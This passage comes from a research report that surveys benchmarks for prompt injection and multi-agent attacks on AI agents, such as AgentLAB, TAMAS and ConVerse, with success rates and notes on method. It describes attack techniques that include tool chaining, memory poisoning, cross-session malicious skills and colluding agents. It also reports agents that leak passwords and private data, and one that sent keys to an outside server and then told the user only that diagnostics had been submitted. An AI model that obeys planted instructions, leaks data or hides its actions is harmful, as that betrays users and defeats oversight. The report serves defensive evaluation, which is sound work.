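When Jain and colleagues scored the same battles with the same checks after only one round, the attack success rate was 0% against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1.0% against Gemini. A single-turn test of these scenarios would therefore have made all three models look almost perfectly secure. The rate was still rising when the battles ended, from 9.0% after ten rounds to 11.4% after 15. The researchers set the 15-round limit to keep computing costs down.

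The choice of attacker mattered about as much as the choice of defender. A tester who used only GPT-5.4 as the attacker would have found a third as many successes as one who used only Opus. Models can also refuse to write attacks, which makes a defender look safer than it is. Together, the three attackers found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best single attacker, though in three times as many battles.

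The overall rates don't show how much results differ between scenarios. Opus and GPT-5.4 have similar totals, but Opus gave away a previous user's password in 9 of 15 battles and GPT-5.4 in only 1 of 15. Gemini accepted the substandard paper in 8 of 15 battles, and the other two never did. Both differences remained when Jain and colleagues repeated these scenarios with 60 battles per defender.

They also added a paragraph to the defender's instructions, telling it to trust the main task material over later additions that contradict it. On six scenarios, this cut the success rate from 40.7% to 25.9%. Successes fell from 13 of 45 to none on the conference scenario but stayed at 18 of 45 on the password scenario.

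### Why attempts are not independent

Some increase over 15 rounds would come from repetition alone. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

because (1 − p)^k is the chance that they all fail. An attack that works 5% of the time would succeed at least once in 15 attempts with probability 1 − 0.95^15, or about 54%.

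This formula gives too high a figure when some cases are much harder than others. For example, if an attack has a 10% chance of success in half the cases and no chance in the rest, the average for a single attempt is still 5%, but after 15 attempts the attack will have succeeded in only 40% of cases, because repetition doesn't help in the impossible half. This is probably why CAISI's success rate levelled off at 80% after 25 attempts. The formula gives too low a figure when the attacker learns from failure, since later attempts are then better than the first.

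Attackers in the 945 battles may have learned from earlier rounds. They won three battles in the first round, a rate of 0.32%. From that rate, the formula predicts a success rate of 4.7% after 15 rounds, but the actual rate was 11.4%. Three first-round successes are too few to show that attackers learned, however. The 95% interval for the first-round rate extends to 0.93%, and 15 independent attempts at that rate would give 13%.

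Jain and colleagues provide much better evidence from a controlled experiment. On three scenarios, they compared attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies with attackers that could see neither. Both had 15 attempts per battle. The attackers with a history won 13 of 36 battles, and those without one won 0 of 36. (Two of the 13 wins are doubtful, because the defender approved code that the attacker had already repaired.) The models, scenarios and budget were the same, so the history is the likely cause of the difference. An attacker that reads a refusal can change its approach, so its next chance of success depends on what it learned. Testers therefore have to run repeated attempts to measure the risk from an adaptive attacker, because they can't calculate it by applying the formula to the result of one attempt.

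Having a history helped Opus as an attacker but not GPT-5.4. With a history, Opus won 11 of its 18 battles and GPT-5.4 won 2 of 18.

Memory can also help the defender. Opus's attack success rate on three scenarios was 57.4% when the defender had no memory of earlier rounds and 31.5% when it did. In both conditions, the attacker's instructions were written for a defender without memory. That doesn't seem to explain the drop, because the rate against a defender with memory fell further, to 14.8%, when Jain and colleagues rewrote the instructions to suit a continuing conversation.

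Most of the drop from 57.4% to 31.5% came from one scenario, in which the defender lists action items from a meeting and the attacker's wins fell from 13 of 18 to 1 of 18. Wins fell from 13 to 11 in the password scenario and stayed at 5 in the conference scenario. Memory clearly helped with one task, but it is hard to say how often it would help with others.

### Replaying attacks that worked

Live attacks are slow and expensive, so a tester might prefer to save and reuse successful ones. Jain and colleagues replayed the input sequences from 62 successful battles, running each sequence three times against each of the three models. The sequences succeeded in 67.2% of trials against the model they had originally worked against, and in 11.8% of trials against the other two.

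Transfer also depended on direction. Sequences developed against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those developed against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114. A ranking based on saved attacks would therefore penalise whichever model the attackers had practised on. Even that model resisted the saved attacks about a third of the time, so a single failed replay is weak evidence that a developer has fixed the problem.

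### What Security Arena leaves out

The defender in these battles has no real tools. It writes a structured answer, such as a list of actions, and a program checks the text. A defender that writes "unlock the door" in the right field counts as compromised, although nothing happens. Because no tool runs, the test can't capture attacks that depend on what a tool returns.

Most combinations of scenario, attacker and defender had only five battles. Even if none of the five succeeded, the true success rate could be as high as 43%. The follow-up experiments used more battles but covered only a few scenarios, some of which the researchers chose because the first results looked interesting.

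The attacker also gets unusually good feedback. An outsider who hides a comment in a company's checklist would not normally see how the agent responded. They might be able to practise on their own copy of the same product, though, so the assumption of good feedback isn't far-fetched.

The results also depend on how success is checked. A broader check that looks for protected values anywhere in the defender's output raises the total from 108 successes to 152. Some of the extra cases are real leaks that the main check missed, but in others the defender only repeated something the attacker had told it. In an abstract for the machine learning conference ICML, Jain and colleagues report success rates of 8.3% to 19.0% for the same matrix, which implies 121 successes. The difference from 108 matches 13 battles that ended early on events the final check does not count as successes, so nobody knows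 whether the attacker would have won them later.

### Attacks in instalments

The defender in Security Arena keeps no memory between rounds, so attackers cannot build an attack piece by piece across them. *ASEval* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces A3S-Bench, a benchmark in which they can. It uses OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and has access to files, the web and the command line. OpenClaw keeps notes and settings from one session to the next, and users can install third-party skills.

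A3S-Bench has 2,254 executable cases, 742 harmless and 1,512 containing an attack. Three language models wrote ordinary multi-turn conversations and the files they refer to, and one of the three then inserted the attacks. Only 20.8% of the attack cases spread the attack over several turns. The others put it in a single user message (48.5%) or a single tool result (30.7%) within a longer conversation. Because the script is fixed in advance, an attacker in A3S-Bench can build up an attack over time but can't react to the agent, which is the reverse of Security Arena.

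Ma and colleagues tested 11 agents, all of them OpenClaw with different models, and ran each attack case three times. On average, the attack succeeded at least once in 51.3% of the cases that spread it over several turns, 40.9% of those with a single user message, and 13.6% of those with a single tool result. The order was the same for all 11 agents.

Spreading an attack over several turns probably makes it harder to notice, since a safeguard that checks one message at a time never checks the attack as a whole. In one case, parts of a script for sending private data to an outside server arrived over several turns, each described as routine maintenance. Ten of the 11 agents ran the finished script. But the three groups contain different cases and different methods of attack, so we can't attribute the whole gap between 40.9% and 51.3% to the number of turns.

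The three runs also show how much attackers gain by repeating an attack unchanged. For the attacks that Ma and colleagues designed specifically for agents, 47.4% of cases succeeded at least once and 21.8% succeeded every time. Their figures imply an average success rate of about 34% for a single run. Three independent runs at that rate would produce at least one success in 72% of cases. The formula's estimate is much too high here because some cases nearly always work on a given agent and others nearly never do.

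Claude Opus 4.5 both wrote the attacks and judged the results. In 200 runs, it disagreed with a human annotator only seven times about whether the attack had succeeded, so the scores seem fairly reliable. The check did not test whether real attackers would write similar attacks.

### Attacks that build up and adapt

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two advantages. Its attacks unfold over several turns, and a team of language models revises them along the way. One model plans the attack, another writes each message or piece of planted text based on what the agent has done, and a third judges whether the attack has worked. The benchmark has 644 cases in 28 environments, some borrowed from AgentDojo. The table describes its five kinds of attack and gives the success rates for two of the six models tested.

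| Attack | Attacker | How it works | Turn limit | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent hijacking | User | Persuades the agent, over several messages, to do something it would normally refuse | 7 | 59.8% | 27.2% |
| Tool chaining | User | Asks for tool calls that are harmless separately and harmful together | 20 | 94.6% | 73.3% |
| Objective drifting | Outsider | Plants content that gradually changes the agent's goal, for example from a low price to a certain brand | 15 | 73.7% | 5.3% |
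| Task injection | Outsider | Plants texts that lead from the user's task to the attacker's by plausible steps | 5 | 21.5% | 0.0% |
| Memory poisoning | Outsider | Gets false preferences into the agent's memory, where they affect later requests | 12 | 51.3% | 38.8% |

The five rates average 28.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 60.2% for GPT-5.1, although the paper gives GPT-5.1's overall rate as 69.9%. Sonnet resisted every task injection but usually failed against tool chaining, probably because its safety training taught it to recognise harmful requests, and no single request in tool chaining is harmful. A developer who looked only at indirect injection would miss this weakness.

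Jiang and colleagues measured what the extra turns add by comparing task injection with a stock AgentDojo attack that makes one attempt. Task injection raised the success rate from 62.5% to 79.9% for GPT-4o and from 2.1% to 21.5% for GPT-5.1. The rate barely changed for Gemini 3 Flash (41.0% and 43.1%) and stayed at zero for Sonnet. The number of turns is not the only difference between the attacks, since task injection is also tailored to each case, while the stock attack always uses the same wording.

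A further experiment with GPT-4o and Qwen-3 helps to separate these effects. The success rate rose steeply when the attacker was allowed more turns, and more slowly when it was allowed more revisions of its text. For those two models at least, the number of turns seems to matter more than how polished each message is.

Jiang and colleagues found mixed results when they tested defences built for single attempts against longer attacks. A detector that scans tool results for planted instructions cut task injection against GPT-4o from 79.9% to 12.7%, but cut memory poisoning against Gemini only from 67.3% to 55.1%. Their conclusion that such defences don't carry over reliably to longer attacks understates how mixed these results are.

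Memory has opposite effects in these experiments and in Security Arena. A record of the conversation can help an agent recognise an attacker who keeps trying, but a long-term memory that outsiders can write to lets them influence sessions they take no part in. A benchmark should therefore specify which kind of memory the agent has.

### Scoring the whole run

When an attack unfolds over many steps, the agent's last message may reveal little about what happened. In the A3S-Bench case with the script, the agent sent passwords and keys to the outside server, then told the user only that it had submitted the diagnostics. Ma and colleagues therefore gave their judge the full record of the run.

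Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCanary*, also score the full record, and include in it the processes started, files changed and network connections made by each tool call. A judging model then gives up to three scores between 0 and 1. Outcome safety measures whether the agent avoided the harm, security awareness whether it recognised the attack, and task utility whether it did the user's legitimate task. For most kinds of attack, the total is

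total = 0.6 × outcome safety + 0.2 × security awareness + 0.2 × task utility

An agent that spots the attack, finishes the user's task and does the harm anyway can still get 0.4, so the separate scores are more useful than the total.

They also reveal agents that stay safe without noticing the attack. On indirect injections, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored over 95 out of 100 for outcome safety but under 25 for awareness. Li and colleagues consider this kind of safety brittle because a slightly different attack might get through. They may be right, but an agent that ignores a planted instruction and gets on with its work has also done what its user wanted, so it is debatable whether it should lose marks for not mentioning the attack.

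AgentCanary includes 77 attacks that run across sessions. In an early session, the user, acting as the attacker, gets the agent to store a malicious rule or install a malicious skill. A harmless-looking request in a later session then triggers the rule or skill. Across 12 models, an average of 51% of runs had an unsafe outcome, compared with 35% for harmful requests made in a single session. On the cross-session attacks, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate, at 24.7%, and GLM-4.7-Flash the highest, at 74.0%. Opus did slightly better on these attacks than on the single-session requests.

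Li and colleagues also took 46 direct requests and had a model refine them using the agent's responses. GPT-5.4 had unsafe outcomes on 10 of the original requests and 18 of the refined ones, but the number fell from 13 to 9 for Opus and from 15 to 9 for Sonnet. More elaborate requests may be easier to recognise as attacks. A real attacker would keep the original wording wherever it worked, so a tester who replaces fixed attacks with refined ones can underestimate the risk. A safer method is to run both versions and count an attack as successful if either works.

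There are two reasons to be cautious about AgentCanary's rankings. First, the judge was Claude Opus 4.6, which also ranked first, 14 points ahead of the next model. Li and colleagues chose it after a small pilot in which its judgements were the closest to those of humans, but a model may still be lenient towards its own behaviour. Second, the agent framework made a large difference to some models' scores. On the same tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 59.0 in OpenClaw and 43.8 in Hermes.

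### A user who can change things too

In most of these benchmarks, an honest user does little except make requests. Real users also answer questions, press for a quick result and change things themselves. Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues (2026) test agents in this situation in *DUMA-Bench*. They call it dual control because both the agent and the user can affect the environment.

The benchmark has 35 tasks in eight areas, including customer support, marketing emails and the management of computing resources. In the passive version, the agent works through the task alone. In the interactive version, it talks to a user simulated by GPT-4o-mini, who also has tools in some tasks. Most of the attacks are in emails, documents, colleagues' notes or misleading tool descriptions rather than in what the simulated user says, although in some tasks the user also puts pressure on the agent.

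Across 14 models, the reported attack success rate rose from 26.9% in the passive version to 41.1% in the interactive one. It rose for every model except Qwen3.5-Plus, but by very different amounts.

| Models | Passive | Interactive |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano | 28.3% | 72.3% |
| The other 11 models | 26.6% | 32.6% |
| All 14 models | 26.9% | 41.1% |

Three closely related models account for about two-thirds of the increase. Aleksandrov and colleagues ran them with the least reasoning the provider allowed, which may have made them unusually easy to mislead. Interaction had a fairly small effect on the other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rates, at 5.0% and 8.6%.

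The effect also varied by area. In marketing, where the agent may come under pressure to send phishing emails, the rate rose from 2.2% to 61.5%. When the attack was in an email the agent retrieved from a mailbox, the rate fell from 61.0% to 57.9%, perhaps because the agent reads the poisoned email whether or not a user is there.

Aleksandrov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say which part of the interaction causes the damage. The interactive version adds a user, a conversation and more opportunities for the environment to change, and the median run has 16 messages instead of 8. Their measure also counts any run that fails a check as a successful attack, even though some checks require the agent to do something and a few tasks contain only a legitimate request. Some of the "attacks" may therefore be ordinary mistakes.

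The full title of DUMA-Bench includes the term "multi-agent", which here covers any two parties that act in a shared environment, so a customer counts as an agent. Only one AI agent is under test, and the other party is a simulated person. One group of tasks concerns "cross-agent manipulation", but the malicious colleague in them exists only as notes that the designers wrote beforehand. DUMA-Bench is therefore a multi-turn test by this report's definition, and it can't show what happens when a compromised AI agent passes its output to another.

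## Multi-agent tests: attacks that pass from one agent to another

In the two-agent version of the vendor case, one agent summarises the checklist for a second agent that controls the mailbox. The outsider's hidden comment can reach the mailbox agent only through the first agent's summary. The mailbox agent can't tell which parts of the summary came from the company and which came from the outsider. It is also likely to do what the summary says, because its job is to act on the first agent's messages.

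Splitting the work between agents could also make the company safer. The summary might leave out the planted instruction, and an agent without email access can't leak anything that way. Testing is needed to find out whether splitting the work reduces the risk overall.

Teams also bring risks that a single agent doesn't have. One member may be hostile, either because an attacker has changed its instructions or because it works for someone else. Harm may also appear only in what the group decides. If seven agents vote on whether to pay an invoice and all rely on the same forged document, the vote will be unanimous and wrong, although every agent answered honestly. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the security of multi-agent systems, describes work in which truthful reports steered a group towards a false belief, and work in which harmless pieces of text became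 harmful in combination.

Methods from older research on fault-tolerant computing offer some protection against hostile agents, but their classical guarantee holds only if less than a third of the group is hostile. A group of seven could therefore tolerate two hostile agents but not three. The guarantee is also less reassuring when all the agents run on the same model or read the same sources, because they may then all make the same mistake.

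### Choices in designing the test

Yang and colleagues define a multi-agent system as one whose participants can be addressed separately and can affect one another. Several agents can share one model, but an agent that drafts a plan and then criticises it is still a single agent. The table lists the main choices a designer makes in addition to those for a single-agent test.

| Choice | Common options | In the vendor case |
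|---|---|---|
| Roles | A planner and an executor, specialists with different tools, or equals | A reader and a mailbox agent |
| Who talks to whom | A star, where every message goes through a coordinator; a chain, where agents work in a fixed order; or a mesh, where any agent can contact any other | A chain of two |
| Where the attacker sits | Outside the system, in the user's seat, inside the team, or in control of shared parts such as the message router | Outside, with access to the checklist |
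| Memory | Private notes, or a store that several agents can read and write | A summary file that both agents can open |
| Unit scored | A message, an agent or a whole run | A whole run |

The meaning of the attack success rate (ASR) depends on the attacker's position. If the attacker is outside the system, the rate includes the difficulty of getting a planted instruction into it. If the tester makes one agent hostile from the start, the rate measures only how much damage that agent can do, not how easily an attacker could take one over.

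The unit the tester counts matters just as much. Suppose a team of four agents does ten runs, and in five of them exactly one agent obeys the attacker, while in the other five none does. The ASR is 50% if the tester counts runs, but 12.5% if the tester counts each agent in each run, since an agent obeyed in 5 of those 40 cases.

### Hostile members of a team

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tests teams of four agents in education, law, finance, healthcare and news. The legal team, for example, has one agent each for research, case analysis, drafting and compliance. Most tasks need two or three of a team's agents. Each field has 20 harmless tasks and ten examples of each of six types of attack, for a total of 100 harmless tasks and 300 attacks. The 211 tools are simulated, and some exist only so that the harness can record when an agent does what the attacker wants.

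The teams run in two popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems, AutoGen and CrewAI. Kavathekar and colleagues compare three arrangements: a coordinator plans and delegates the work, the agents take turns in a fixed order, or each agent chooses who goes next. CrewAI has no equivalent of the third. They tested all ten models in AutoGen and seven of them in CrewAI. None of the models, which include GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-32B, is current.

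The table gives the ASR in AutoGen, averaged over the ten models. Each average covers 500 trials.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Coordinator | Fixed order | Free handoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | Adds a malicious instruction to the user's request | 81.8% | 78.6% | 67.6% |
| Impersonation | Adds a false claim that someone in authority made the request | 78.2% | 80.2% | 82.0% |
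| Indirect injection | Plants an instruction in what a tool returns | 27.4% | 56.4% | 51.8% |
| Byzantine agent | Makes one agent give false or useless answers | 43.6% | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| Colluding agents | Makes two agents work together towards a harmful goal | 4.2% | 13.0% | 2.8% |
| Contradicting agents | Makes two agents with similar jobs give conflicting answers | 9.8% | 23.2% | 14.4% |

Using a coordinator halved the success of indirect injection compared with running the agents in a fixed order. For GPT-4o the rate fell further, from 50% to 8%. On harmless tasks, GPT-4o made 79% of the necessary tool calls with a coordinator and only 49% in a fixed order, so incompetence doesn't explain the drop. The coordinator may help because it plans before any agent reads the planted text, much like the AgentDojo defence that made an agent choose its tools in advance. The coordinator gave no such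 protection against direct injection, where the malicious instruction is part of the request it plans from.

The collusion rates are low partly because Kavathekar and colleagues count a success only if both hostile agents call their attack tools. If at least one doing so counts as a success, the average rates rise from 4.2% to 21.6% with a coordinator, from 13.0% to 34.2% in a fixed order, and from 2.8% to 22.2% with free handoff. One rogue agent may be enough to cause harm, so the higher figures are probably closer to what a company would care about.

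The two sets of figures don't fully agree. For Llama 3.1 8B in a fixed order, both agents reportedly succeeded in 34% of cases and at least one of them in 20%, which is impossible if the same check produced both numbers. GPT-4o judged the attacks that needed interpretation, and its verdicts on colluding and contradicting agents matched human labels with F1 scores of 90% and 75%, respectively. The 20% may come from the tool logs instead.

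Kavathekar and colleagues also tested a seventh attack, in which a hostile agent only tried to persuade the others. They left it out of the benchmark because it failed with every model and in every arrangement, which suggests that any trust agents may place in each other's messages has limits.

The paper's safety score combines refusals and failed attacks, and deducts marks when an attack fails without a refusal. Like AgentCanary's awareness score, it seems to penalise an agent that ignores a planted instruction and finishes its user's task. The attack success rates are easier to interpret.

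Kavathekar and colleagues conclude that coordination creates risks beyond those of single agents. That is true by definition for collusion, which needs at least two agents. But direct injection, indirect injection and impersonation also work on single agents. Because TAMAS has no single-agent runs on the same tasks, its results can't show whether a team resists these attacks better or worse than one agent.

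### Dealing with someone else's agent

In TAMAS, all four agents are supposed to be on the same side. In *CONVERSE*, Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi (2026) study an assistant that negotiates with an agent from another organisation. The assistant helps a customer plan a trip, buy a home or choose insurance, and it can read the customer's emails, calendar, and medical and financial records. The other agent represents a service provider that offers 158 to 184 options, and it may be malicious.

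The benchmark, usually written ConVerse, has 12 fictional customers and 864 attacks. The provider's agent tries to obtain private information in 611 attacks, and in the other 253 it tries to get the assistant to act against the customer, for example by buying unnecessary extras, cancelling existing plans or sending a damaging email. It carries out the attack while working on the customer's request, gives a plausible reason for each improper request, and drops the attack after a few turns if the assistant resists. A language model simulates the customer's files and tools.

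The hardest cases involve information that the provider needs only in general terms. An estate agent may need to know that a customer wants a guest room, but not who visits, how often or from which city. Claude Sonnet 4 gave away the unnecessary details in 94% of such cases in insurance and 91% in real estate. It also leaked information unrelated to the task in 58% of cases in insurance and 72% in real estate.

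Gomaa and colleagues tested seven models. The table shows their results for travel, the only field in which they report all seven.

| Model | Private information leaked | Harmful action succeeded | Parts of the trip planned (privacy tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.5% | 55.3% | 96.6% |
| Grok 3 | 68.0% | 42.9% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2% | 32.6% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.8% | 4.4% | 95.2% |
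| o3-mini | 53.4% | 17.7% | 75.5% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 32.5% | 2.2% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6% | 19.0% | 83.1% |

Gomaa and colleagues infer that more capable models leak more, because an assistant that uses more of the customer's data makes better plans and also has more to give away. The pattern is fairly loose, since Claude Sonnet 4 planned almost as much of the trip as GPT-5 but leaked much less and took less than a tenth as many harmful actions. Instructions to consider whether each disclosure was necessary cut leaks from 67% to 44% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 28% to 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

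GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models tested, but its judgements don't seem to have been biased in its own favour. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the same runs, the success rate of privacy attacks on GPT-5 fell from 88.5% to 81.6%, and no other model's rate changed by more than five points. Judging was also fairly mechanical, since the judge looked for known pieces of private information in the assistant's messages.

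ConVerse is close to the border between multi-turn and multi-agent tests, because it tests only the assistant and a human fraudster could have typed the provider's messages. Gomaa and colleagues didn't compare AI and human counterparts, so their results show how assistants treat a plausible stranger, but not whether it matters that the stranger is an AI agent.

### The same task with one agent and with several

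A tester needs to give the same task to a single agent to find out what teamwork changes. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using three existing benchmarks of harmful requests: 100 tasks in a web browser, 160 in programming and 44 on a desktop computer. The attacker is the user, so the agents ought to refuse.

The researchers tested one standalone agent and 12 kinds of team on the same tasks, with the same scoring rules. The teams differed in their roles, in who talked to whom, and in how much of one another's work the agents could see. The table shows how often GPT-4o completed the harmful task in some of these arrangements.

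| Arrangement | Browser | Programming | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Planner and one executor | 5.0% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| Coordinator and two specialists | 38.0% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
| Coordinator and four specialists (star) | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Four specialists in a chain | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Four specialists in a mesh | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

In the browser, a coordinator with two specialists completed 3.8 times as many harmful tasks as the single agent. It also did slightly better on harmless tasks (95.2% against 92.9%), so a developer who tested only for usefulness would have preferred it. No arrangement was safest in all three settings. Of the ways to connect four specialists, the star was the riskiest in the browser and the safest in the other two settings.

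Hagag and colleagues recorded whether the agents refused while planning, refused after the work had been divided up, took some harmful action without finishing, or completed the task. The researchers think specialists are easier to misuse because each receives only a small, innocent-looking step. That is probably part of the explanation, but it can't explain why refusals during planning fell from 75% with a single agent to 40% with two specialists, because the coordinator read the whole request, just as the single agent had. Perhaps a model told to divide up work is less likely to consider whether it should do the work at all. Some of the effect may also come from the wording of the coordinator's prompt, since a coordinator needs different instructions from a standalone agent.

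The choice of model mattered more than the arrangement of agents. On the browser tasks, GPT-5.4 never exceeded 3% and Claude Sonnet 4 never exceeded 7% in any arrangement. With two specialists, Qwen3-VL rose from 9% to 40% and Llama 70B from 27% to 42%. GPT-5.4 was less secure on the desktop, where it completed 11.4% of the harmful tasks alone and 15.9% with a planner and one executor, but that increase is only from five to seven of 44 tasks.

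Shared memory had no consistent effect. When all the agents could see the full history, GPT-4o's rate on programming tasks rose from 17.5% to 23.8% in the star and fell from 20.6% to 15.0% in the mesh. Some changes are too small to interpret. In the desktop mesh, the rise from 13.6% to 18.2% means eight harmful tasks instead of six.

### How to attribute a failure to teamwork

The comparison by Hagag and colleagues is close to a matched comparison, in which the single agent and the team have the same model, task, tools, planted text, number of attempts and success check, and differ only in how the work is divided. In an invented example, a tester writes 100 versions of the vendor case, each with a planted comment, and runs every version once with a single agent and once with the reader and the mailbox agent.

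| | Team leaks | Team doesn't leak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent leaks | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Single agent doesn't leak | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

The team's ASR was 35%, but the single agent also leaked in 20% of cases, so dividing the work added 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 24. A tester who ran only the team might blame teamwork for the full 35%. In the table, the team failed in 20 cases where the single agent was safe, and the reverse happened in five. Some of these differences will be due to chance, and repeated runs would show how many.

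Yang and colleagues would call the weakness "inherited" from the single agent if the team's rate had also been 20%. They call a rise from 20% to 35% an effect "amplified" by interaction. If the single agent had never leaked, they would attribute the failure to the combination of agents. The tester should also compare performance without an attack, since a single agent may look safe only because it can't manage all the tools.

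Some failures have no single-agent version, because one agent can't collude with itself or rig a vote. To test for these, the tester should keep the same team and change only the relationship being studied. For collusion, two hostile agents could exchange messages in half the runs and have no contact in the other half. If the group reaches the wrong decision equally often in both, the hostile agents' communication isn't the cause.

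### Following an instruction from agent to agent

A matched comparison can show that teamwork made an attack more successful, but not where in the team the attack got through. *Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026) follows planted instructions through each step. In the two-agent version, agent A reads a web page or PDF and writes a summary to shared memory. Agent B reads the summary and sends a report. The attacker can edit only the original document, and wants agent B to send a report to the attacker's address as well.

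Every planted text contains a random code, and the harness searches for the code in each tool call. It records how far the code gets:

- Exposed: the code is in the text that agent A receives.
- Persisted: agent A writes the code into shared memory.
- Relayed: agent B reads the code from memory.
- Executed: the code appears in an outgoing tool call.

Wang made 950 runs with five models. At least 256 of these had no attack, and many of the attack runs involved only one agent. The overall ASR without a defence was 53% for GPT-4o-mini, 25% for DeepSeek Chat, 3% for GPT-5-mini and zero for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

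The PDF tests best show what a final ASR can leave out. In the runs below, three per model, the same model played both agents and the document contained a visible planted instruction.

| Model | Exposed | Persisted | Relayed | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
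| DeepSeek Chat | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini all have an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5-mini never opened the PDF, so it wasn't attacked, but it didn't do its job. Claude Haiku read the planted text and left the code out of its summary. GPT-4o-mini passed the code on, and the attack failed only because agent B didn't act on it.

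These differences matter when a developer replaces one of the agents. GPT-4o-mini's summaries led to a successful attack in all three runs when DeepSeek was agent B, and in two of three when Claude Haiku was. Claude Haiku removed the instruction when it wrote the summary itself, but sometimes obeyed it when another model had written the summary. GPT-4o-mini was also less safe when paired with a different model, and obeyed the instruction in all three runs when DeepSeek was agent A. Wang suggests that DeepSeek copied the instruction word for word while GPT-4o-mini paraphrased it. These results are only tentative because each pair was run three times. The 95% interval for two successes in three runs is 21% to 94%.

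The web page tests used more runs. The code reached an outgoing call in all eight runs with GPT-4o-mini and all eight with DeepSeek. With GPT-5-mini, it entered shared memory in 3 of 20 runs, and the attack succeeded in all three. It never entered memory in 40 runs with the two Claude models. Wang concludes that developers should add a model that filters out planted instructions wherever one agent writes something for another to read. This idea is worth testing further, but all the experiments use undisguised attacks and one kind of task, a document summary followed by an email.

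The method also tracks the code rather than the instruction itself. If agent A's summary dropped the code but kept the attacker's request, the harness would record that the attack had ended there, even if agent B went on to email the attacker. The harness could also record that an attack had continued when an agent had only quoted the code to explain why it refused. Wang checked 22 successful attacks by hand and found no such case.

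### What 44 evaluations measure

Few multi-agent evaluations include either a single-agent baseline or a record of how an attack spread. In a review published in September 2026, Yang and colleagues examined 44 works whose main contribution is evaluating the security of multi-agent systems. These include TAMAS but not the other three studies described above. Forty-two test an attack or another kind of failure, and 16 of those also test a defence. The remaining two measure privacy without an attacker.

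Twenty-one works study effects that a single agent could also show, but only six include a single-agent comparison. (An appendix to the review marks eight works as having such a comparison, perhaps because two fall outside this group.) The other 15 show that an attack works on a team, but not whether it would have worked just as well on one agent. Thirty-six works study effects that need more than one agent, and 12 of these vary the relationship that is supposed to matter. Some works study both kinds of effect, so the two groups overlap.

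Thirteen of the 44 works calculate their own ASR. Some count messages, others agents or runs, and they define success differently, so an ASR of 60% can describe different events in different works. Yang and colleagues recommend more specific names, such as "per-run ASR". Readers often can't convert one kind of rate into another, because only 18 of the 44 works state exactly how many agents took part. More works describe which agents can communicate with each other (38) and name the models used (32).

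Twenty works examine full records of each run, and another 20 examine the agents' messages or actions. Two look only at how each episode ended, and two only at the final output. A full record shows what happened and in what order, but not which message led to which action. Of the 20 works with full records, only Agent-BOM reports an explicit graph of these dependencies. Wang's four stages are a simple version of the same idea, for a team with only one route from the document to the mailbox. Even with a complete graph, a tester would have to repeat the run without a particular message to prove that it caused the harm.

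The team of agents is also fixed in 42 of the 44 evaluations, and the other two let agents create a few new agents under a single administrator. Ten of the 44 use games of deception or negotiation. These settings make experiments easier to control, but they can't show how a hostile agent gets into a system, how it gains the other agents' trust, or whether removing it also undoes what it wrote to shared memory. These questions will matter more if agents from different companies start working together regularly.

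Of the 44 works, 39 compare conditions within their own experiments, and 31 identify code, data or other material that might help someone repeat them. Combining parts of different benchmarks is harder because they use different formats for tasks, attacks and success checks. Running one benchmark's attacks on another's team of agents would usually require writing software to connect them.

Although there are 44 such evaluations, an earlier survey of 25 benchmarks found none that tested communication between agents. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) calls this attack surface "largely understudied". Many of the benchmarks it covers tested the user's request or the output of tools instead.

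The difference is partly due to timing. The survey first appeared in October 2025, and at least ten of the 44 works are from 2026. But scope must matter too, because a later version of the survey cites benchmarks from 2026 and still leaves TAMAS and ConVerse out of its discussion of benchmarks. Shahriar and colleagues cover 274 papers on every aspect of agent security, including the use of agents to find software flaws, and benchmarks are a small part of that. Yang and colleagues looked specifically for work on multi-agent systems, and counted case studies, games and even a software archive with no accompanying paper as evaluations. Shahriar and colleagues do describe an attack that intercepts and rewrites messages between agents, with a success rate above 70% in most of the systems tested, but they list it under attacks, not among the 25 benchmarks.

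## Public red-team competitions

Researchers or language models wrote most of the attacks in the benchmarks described so far. A public red-team competition gets its attacks from outsiders, as the online game behind b3 did. Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The organisers choose the systems, set the rules, decide what counts as success, and award prizes to the best attackers.

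CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that competitions are useful because real attackers keep adapting, while leading models increasingly resist known attacks. Contestants may try something that no benchmark designer thought of. They also all face the same success check, so the organisers can compare models in a way that bug reports wouldn't allow.

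### The 2025 competition

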